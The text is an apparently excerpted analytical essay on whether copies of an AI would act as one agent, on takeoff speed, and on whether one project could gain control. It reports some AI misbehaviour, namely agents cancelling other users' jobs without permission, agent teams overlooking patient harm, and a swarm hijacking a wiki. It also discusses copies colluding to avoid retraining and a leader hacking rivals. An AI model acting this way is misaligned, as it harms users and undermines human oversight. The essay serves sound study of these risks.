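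Exact copying matters more to the dispute about lone geniuses. A copy includes the AI's memories as well as its code, so if one AI has spent a year learning a job, every copy starts with a year's experience. An accountancy firm could train one AI as a tax specialist, run 10,000 copies of it in the weeks before a filing deadline, then pause them without losing anything they had learned.

Copies can also keep learning from one another after they separate. When a neural network learns from an example, the training program calculates a small adjustment to each of its weights. A thousand copies can study a thousand different examples, average their adjustments and all apply the result, so each copy learns from examples it has never seen. The players who faced Kasparov had to put their analysis into words before they could share it. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of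 superintelligent AIs would eventually develop much faster than ours. They caution that agents sometimes learn poorly from recordings of another agent's experience, because watching a decision doesn't always reveal enough about cause and effect to learn how to make it.

Digital minds may have weaknesses too. Analogue machinery could in principle use less energy than digital machinery. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep general ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might not need such ideas, and so might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of these ideas, but it is unclear whether it gives enough.

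### Karnofsky's estimate

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates how many copies the first developer of a human-level AI could run. He assumes that training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, just as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than using it costs one person. Once training ends, the computers used for it can run copies.

His figures are based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the world. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

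10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, enough for the developer to run about 300 million copies for a year each. According to Karnofsky, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

These comparisons understate the amount of work, because the copies would run day and night. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year works 1,920 hours, while an AI that never stops works 8,760, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as more than a billion full-time employees. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run on less computing power, which might soon bring their numbers into the billions.

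Karnofsky's estimate depends on the ratio between two very uncertain numbers, the compute used to train the AI and the compute needed to run each copy. His figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the developer could run only about 30 million copies. An AI that had to think for a long time before each answer would also need more compute to run. But Karnofsky chose figures for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036, and he notes that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would make the population larger.

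### How many AI workers today's computers could run

Several people have since made similar estimates for real hardware. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They described the calculation as speculative. Dylan Patel, founder of the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts OpenAI's AI workforce at 10 million and expects it to reach a billion within three years, according to a Chinese news item from Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI and Anthropic's AI Workforce Will Exceed All of Humanity*.

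01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from what customers pay for AI, about $90 billion a year, rather than from what the hardware could do. The paper also assumes that each worker is very productive, generating 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second over 160 hours of work each month, for a total of 57.6 million.

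AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at about 10 words a second. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, each of 01.me's workers thinks more than seven times as fast as a person, and together they do the thinking of about 50 million people. In the AI 2027 scenario, a leading company runs a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which is also equivalent to 50 million people. So estimates that look very different can agree fairly well when they define a worker the same way.

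The most recent of these estimates is also the closest to Karnofsky's. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate how many AI chips companies could make from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, although delays in building data centres might leave some chips idle. The number of agents that existing chips can run is growing faster than the chips' raw computing power. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, raw computing power grew 2.6 times over the same year.

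Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies therefore seems reasonable for a human-level system, and perhaps cautious. But a world total overstates what any one AI could use. Epoch AI reports that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced models, though the leading companies may soon control much more of it. Most of those companies' agents would also be working for customers. Grace argues that what matters is how much of this labour AI systems direct towards taking power for themselves, and that this share could stay tiny for a long time.

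### Two million agents with nothing to do together

A large population may still achieve very little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. They define collective intelligence as a group's ability to do better than its best member could do alone:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

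Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what agent *i* achieves alone on problem *x*, *g* is what the group achieves, and *I* is how its members interact. Groups pass this test easily on additive tasks but have much more difficulty on best-attempt ones.

The researchers had their own agents pose as ordinary users and post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. More than 98 per cent of the posts received no comments. On the 35 that did, the discussion reached the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each working alone. The researchers also removed direct answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better, five did worse and one was unaffected.

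Easier tasks showed that the agents often failed because they did not reply. In one, the researchers posted school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among the comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were correct. In another, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 threads received no replies, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the count correctly.

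Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone. But their experiment is weak evidence about copies that someone has deliberately organised, because MoltBook's agents had no common task and no reason to answer. People who work for effective organisations would probably also ignore an arithmetic problem on a poster in a railway station.

### Teams with a manager and a task

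In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) organised their agents into teams, each with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the team had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

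Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points for the next two, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

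The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

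The sepsis result doesn't mean that AI teams are incompetent. A program that misses more cases also costs less, so the teams were making a different choice from the single agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites earlier work on simulated firms that found teams of agents more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. Still, nine copies of Mythos Preview let through a harm that one copy working alone would usually have prevented, which counts against the idea that copies of one AI automatically behave like one large mind.

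Paliskara and colleagues studied agents with less in common. Each agent served a different user, and the users had to share something scarce. The agents could message one another. The researchers used five models and 77 scenarios to compare these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The table shows how two of the models did in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

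| What users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

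When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead interfered with one another, cancelling or shrinking each other's jobs without permission an average of four to seven times per trial. The group usually scored higher in these trials than in trials of the same scenario without interference, even though the interference was inconsiderate to individual users.

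Many of the failures resembled ordinary office problems, such as unread messages and unclear instructions. When the assistants made group bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the important request, but had read it in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Forcing agents to read their messages before paying fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed bookings. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator.

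Since a few instructions or a team leader can repair much of the damage, these studies give critics only limited support. They also didn't test one of the main advantages of being digital, which is that copies can pool what they have learned by averaging adjustments to their weights. The agents instead communicated much as people do, by writing messages or files, and those in Srinivasan and colleagues' study couldn't see one another's reasoning.

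Whether adding more agents helps also depends on the task. Paliskara and colleagues cite a comparison of 260 set-ups in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. They also note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A hard research problem can have many approaches for agents to try at once, but on a task with a fixed order of steps, most of them would have to wait.

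### Debates inside one model

A single AI may get some of the benefits of a team. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning written out by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with the output of ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' text read much more like a conversation, with questions and answers, changes of point of view and objections to earlier suggestions. The share of attempts containing questions followed by answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for a chat model built from the same base, even after the researchers adjusted for DeepSeek-R1's longer answers.

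To test whether this helps, the researchers strengthened a pattern in a small reasoning model's internal activity that is associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They did this while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and its reasoning contained more self-questioning. In another experiment, they trained small models on examples of either dialogue or monologue before rewarding them for correct answers. One model reached 40 per cent accuracy when it started with dialogues and about 18 per cent when it started with monologues. For another model, the advantage of dialogue was largest early on, and a version trained without dialogues eventually caught up.

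The experiments used small models and simple tasks, and relied on another AI to judge how many voices were present in the reasoning. Still, the results make the distinction between an individual and a group less clear. Groups may be clever partly because their members challenge one another, and a single model can learn to do some of this by itself, without unread messages or confusion over who is responsible. But every voice in such a debate comes from the same weights, so none can supply a fact the model never learned.

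### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies in separate conversations have the same problem. A crowd's average guess is often accurate because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose that each copy's estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* estimates is then

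σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the answers of more copies reduces the errors that are independent across copies, but not the errors they share. If the correlation between copies' errors is only 0.1, the average of a million copies is no more accurate than the average of ten independent people who are each as accurate as one copy. If the correlation is 1, a million copies are no more accurate than one.

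In one experiment, shared reasoning left a group of AI agents worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

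A small difference in input is sometimes enough to make copies of a model behave differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, but made no difference to groups running on Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice every time.

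Identical mistakes matter less when each copy's work adds to the total. A hundred million copies can write a hundred million computer programs even if they all have the same bad habits. In a conflict, however, a trick that fools one copy would probably fool the rest, giving the AI's opponents an advantage they wouldn't have against a human army.

A developer could make the copies more varied by retraining some of them as specialists, as Genewein and colleagues suggest. They imagine one AI society that is a huge collective of nearly identical members constantly sharing knowledge, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, and another that is a market of extremely diverse specialists. The specialists would be less likely to all make the same mistake at once, but they might also have different goals.

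### Why corporations haven't taken over

Grace points out that the argument for AI takeover works almost as well for corporations. Corporations pursue goals such as profit, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would prefer, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take control of the future, yet people generally treat them as a source of manageable problems. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for this. Corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. But anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument and show that AI differs from corporations in that respect.

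The East India Company is the nearest thing to an exception. It governed much of India with its own army, which shows that a business can gain the power of a state. It lost that power to the British government in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled.

Defenders of the AI argument can reply that this is the difference Grace asks for. Employees have their own aims. They want higher pay and shorter hours, they leave to join competitors, and some report their employers' crimes. A company that planned to overthrow a government would need thousands of people to keep a secret that most of them had good reason to reveal. Copies of an AI all come from the same training. If that training produced an aim that conflicts with human aims, every copy might share it, and none would need to be paid or persuaded to pursue it.

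Karnofsky extends this reply to AIs from different companies. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he doubts that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He argues that if they collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of people. Coordination among such AIs is a much stronger assumption than cooperation among copies, since AIs from different companies have had different training and may have little in common except that they aren't human.

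Even exact copies might not share an aim. Two identical people who both want the last seat on a train are rivals because they want the same thing. Copies can all work together if they want the same outcome for the world, such as a particular company dominating its market. If each wants something for itself, such as to complete its own task or keep running, they may have to compete for computers. Instructions from different users can also bring copies into conflict. In Paliskara and colleagues' booking experiment, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 72 per cent of the trials with Opus 5, although the agents all ran on the same model.

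### What would show that copies share an aim

Such results show that copies follow the different instructions people give them. The worry about takeover is that they might also share an aim nobody gave them, and the team experiments did not test for one. A more direct test would give copies of the same model conflicting instructions, then offer them a chance to gain something they might all want, such as protection from retraining, at their users' expense. If they cooperated to get it, and mixed groups of different models did not, that would be good evidence of a shared aim beyond their instructions. The evidence would be stronger if some copies abandoned their own tasks, or accepted being shut down, to help the others. If copies instead reported one another to the people in charge, they would look more like separate employees than parts of a single agent.

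The shared aim would also have to last. Copies might develop different aims if they spend months on different work or if developers retrain them as specialists. Researchers could run the same test before and after these changes, and in groups of different sizes. Cooperation among four copies is poor evidence that four million would cooperate, since participation in the computing-budget experiment had already collapsed at sixteen.

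Real incidents are harder to interpret. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki in the spring of 2026. The incident shows that agents can do harm together outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that they had a common aim of their own, because they had all been assigned the goal of solving a security task.

Copies could be dangerous without perfect unity, just as some armies and revolutionary movements win despite deserters and informers. For the reply to Grace to succeed, copies would have to stay loyal to one another more reliably than employees do to a company, while working on a project that would harm everyone outside it. None of these studies compared AI teams with human teams on that kind of task.

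## What this means for how fast AI takes off and whether one project pulls ahead

Even if the copies of one AI were perfectly loyal to one another, rival projects would have copies of their own. Whether one project could pull ahead of the rest depends on where progress comes from. A single project can't easily get far ahead if progress comes from a whole economy, in which millions of people and machines buy, sell and imitate improvements, because it relies on the others for most of what it uses. But if progress comes mainly from minds designing better minds, a project with slightly better AI could use it to build even better AI, and its lead might grow.

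Writers on takeoff often merge three separate claims: that it will be fast, that one project will lead it, and that the lead will give that project control of the world. If AI doubled the world economy every few months, that would be a fast takeoff even if thousands of companies shared in the growth. And a clear leader may not control very much. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, but it doesn't control the chip industry or the Dutch government.

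### Hanson's imaginary company

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the first two claims in blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" is their nickname for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools often improve one another in cycles, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

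The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team spent years doing so, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference to the team. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. This is close to Muthukrishna and Henrich's idea of a collective brain.

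Yudkowsky thought Engelbart lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A mouse makes a programmer's work easier, but it doesn't make the programmer smarter at designing the next one. An AI that improved its own design would use the improved design to make the next improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams of toolmakers do.

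Engelbart's failure is better evidence about small teams than about AI. His team needed an outside community partly because it was small, whereas a company that could run millions of copies of an AI might have them do much of that community's work. The company would still need other people's chips, electricity and money, and Engelbart's team broke up because it lost outside money.

Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Leads grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards or need one another's products, and when the law stops anyone from winning too much. With more competitors, the best is usually closer to the second best but further ahead of the average.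 Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had become much leakier.

### Whether improvements spread like knowledge or like genes

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky illustrated the possible speeds of takeoff with a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* would stand for how much further improvement each improvement brings. If *k* is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI grows exponentially, as the world economy already does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that an economy with AI would take between a month and a year to double. If *k* is far above 1, the AI becomes vastly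 more intelligent before anyone can build a new chip factory.

Small differences in *k* can greatly change how fast a reaction grows. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few neutrons emerge late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show why a smooth trend is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't understand the process behind it, not as evidence that AI would behave like uranium.

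A high *k* would make takeoff fast, but it would not by itself put one project in the lead. Yudkowsky addressed this by asking why the most advanced country doesn't move further and further ahead of the rest, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Our ancestors did leave chimpanzees further and further behind, because genes for better brains could not pass from one species to the other.

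The dispute over whether one project will pull ahead therefore depends largely on whether improvements in AI spread between projects, as knowledge does, or stay where they arose, as genes do. Yudkowsky described two extremes.

| | Local takeoff | Distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Designs | Too different for AIs to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely |
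| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly sold or published |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | The whole economy of AIs |
| Very large AIs | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Leads | Seven days' lead becomes a technological gulf | Small leads stay small |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mostly because he expected self-improvement to bring such large gains that the other conditions would hardly matter. He illustrated this with a case he thought too extreme to believe, in which a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds. No rival would happen to discover the trick in the same five seconds, however many rivals there were. But he noted that chess programs had improved faster once their makers shared code. This and Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike persuaded him that a distributed takeoff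 was "not completely unthinkable". Events have favoured Hanson on the similarity of designs, since the leading companies now all build large language models.

Neither version has to start with a godlike AI. Yudkowsky thought Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, was far more than an intelligence explosion needed. He suggested that something like a fast, parallel von Neumann would be enough, if an explosion is possible, and guessed that it would start well before AI reached that level. The AI that started it might be very good at computer science and still bad at charming people. The local story therefore begins with the weak version of the assumption in a single field and relies on self-improvement to reach the middle version.

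### A social intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers affiliated with Google, reject the local picture altogether. They write that the idea of a "single, titanic mind" raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group rather than upgrades to individual brains. Their examples are the growth of primate groups, human language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

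They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in a system that grows "like a city". One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people, and a person might join several such groups in a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

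Evans and colleagues think fear of a single mind leads to rules against a technology that may never exist. They would put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. A court works because judge, lawyer and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. AI systems could have similar roles in checking one another. A labour department's AI, for instance, might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias.

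The history that Evans and colleagues describe supports their claim that intelligence is social, but it gives little evidence of how widely that intelligence will be shared. A leading company could own a whole society of agents and run it in its own data centres without letting anyone else benefit. Writing and bureaucracy were social inventions too, and states that had them used them to rule people who did not. Even if Evans and colleagues are right that there will be no titanic mind, one project could still pull ahead.

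### How long a lead would have to be

The speed of takeoff affects how much a lead matters. As an illustration, suppose a leading project has a quarter of the world's computing power for AI and everyone else together has the rest. The relevant measure is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. The others have three times as much hardware, so the leader needs algorithms three times as efficient to match them combined.

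Suppose also that everyone's algorithms improve along the same path, with the followers some months behind. If efficiency triples each year, the leader has to be 12 months ahead. If AI begins to do the research and raises growth to thirtyfold a year, a threefold advantage takes only about 4 months. For a leader with a share *s* of the hardware, when efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lead required in years is

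ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) ÷ ln *g*

| Leader's share of computing power | Lead needed if efficiency triples each year | Lead needed at thirtyfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 4 months |
| 40% | 4 months | 6 weeks |

The leader's share of the hardware matters about as much as the speed of research. A seven-day lead would be enough for a project with a quarter of the hardware only if efficiency tripled every week.

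The newsletter Understanding AI expected rivals to match the first superhuman AI within months. On these figures, that would be soon enough to stop a leader that had a quarter of the hardware if growth stayed near its old pace, but perhaps not if growth rose to thirtyfold.

The model leaves out many factors, most of which would help the followers. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, spies steal code, and rivals learn from published papers or by studying a product. Imitation is also usually faster than invention, because the imitator knows that the thing can work. Followers could form an alliance and pool their best methods, though if they don't cooperate at all, the leader doesn't need to match their combined total. But a leader might use its better AI to earn money and buy more chips, or keep its best AI to itself so that only its own research speeds up. The model also ignores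 experiments that take a fixed time however good the algorithms are.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how imitation can work. He thought that in a distributed takeoff, nobody could solve 90 per cent of the problem of predicting protein shapes before someone else could solve 88 per cent of it. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold scored far above every rival in the field's main competition. That result looked more like a local takeoff, but DeepMind's lead lasted less than a year. By July 2021 a team at the University of Washington had approached AlphaFold's accuracy, partly by building on ideas DeepMind had described publicly, and DeepMind released its own code that month.

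### How much AI speeds up AI research

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, no AI could do much AI research. By late 2026 the leading companies were publishing figures on how much of this research their systems did. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

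METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models are included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

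Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This matters to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky because it suggests that Anthropic thinks it has knowledge its rivals lack but could quickly use if it leaked.

The data also look different to people outside the companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the METR study, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The case for a lasting acceleration becomes much clearer when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

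Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his population of copies, now works at METR but did not take part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double:

1. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. She puts the figure at roughly two to three times.
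2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. She guesses that the total is now about ten times.

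Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares this to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than giving each one nine colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. We would expect hiring to fall short if much of the work consists of best-attempt tasks. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

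Cotra's calculation also gives a reason to be cautious about that extrapolation. If ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress, then experiments and the growing difficulty of research are slowing progress considerably. In Yudkowsky's terms, a single doubling of speed doesn't show that *k* is above 1, which would require each improvement in AI to add more than enough research labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

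Her estimate does change how much a lead might matter. In the illustration, efficiency had been tripling each year. If it now grew two to three times as fast, it would rise 9- to 27-fold each year. A leader with a quarter of the hardware would then need a lead of only four to six months, provided its rivals' algorithms followed the same path.

OpenAI's figures describe the work its agents do more than the resulting progress. In September it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents did three days' work for each day worked by its human researchers. By October, agent running time averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says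 agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of progress because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), also estimates how often the agents succeed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The agents were also much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed three quarters of the time when writing the complex code that runs finished models.

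According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the report still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's programming assistant had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. In its September account, OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggested, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

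Judgement may be one of those bottlenecks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, found that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that could run any experiment but couldn't tell which ones were worth running would speed up research a good deal, but people would still have to direct it.

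By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational effort. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

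These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much easier than doing so alone. If research is getting harder, AI's help might be just enough to keep progress at its old rate, so AI could be a major factor without speeding progress up. He may also have been describing newer models, or using looser language than is usual in a safety report.

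There is good evidence that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, and weaker evidence that this is happening everywhere. If one company is accelerating while its rivals aren't, it could build a lead.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Public scores don't show any company with a large lead. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on the testing firm's intelligence index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had 53, and its GPT-6.1 Sol had 52. Google's previous model of comparable size, from more than seven months earlier, scored 30, so Google gained about 3 points a month. At that pace, a one-point gap would represent roughly nine days of progress. This conversion is crude, since a point may be harder to gain at the top of the scale. But Artificial Analysis says Google has returned to the top three laboratories, which suggests that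 a company that falls behind can still catch up.

Models with equal scores can differ in efficiency, which is what matters in the illustration. Before a temporary discount, Google's model cost $3.98 for each task in the index, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 74 cents. Prices differ from costs because companies choose their profit margins. Still, prices for almost the same score varied fivefold, so a tie on an index doesn't rule out the threefold advantage that the leader in the illustration needed.

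Unreleased models make it even harder to judge how far ahead any company is. A company with a six-month lead might keep its best system for its own research, as UberTool planned to do with its tools, and so appear level with its rivals. The public evidence therefore suggests that the race is close but doesn't prove it.

### From a lead to control

In a faster takeoff, a lead of the same length gives a bigger advantage in software, but not in construction. A leader four months ahead when efficiency grows thirtyfold a year has the same advantage in algorithms as one a year ahead when efficiency triples annually. But unless AI also speeds up construction, a power station or an arms factory takes as long to build in either case, and the first leader has only a third of the time before its rivals catch up. That leader would have to rely on quick actions, such as breaking into computer systems,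 or use its head start to stop its rivals from catching up.

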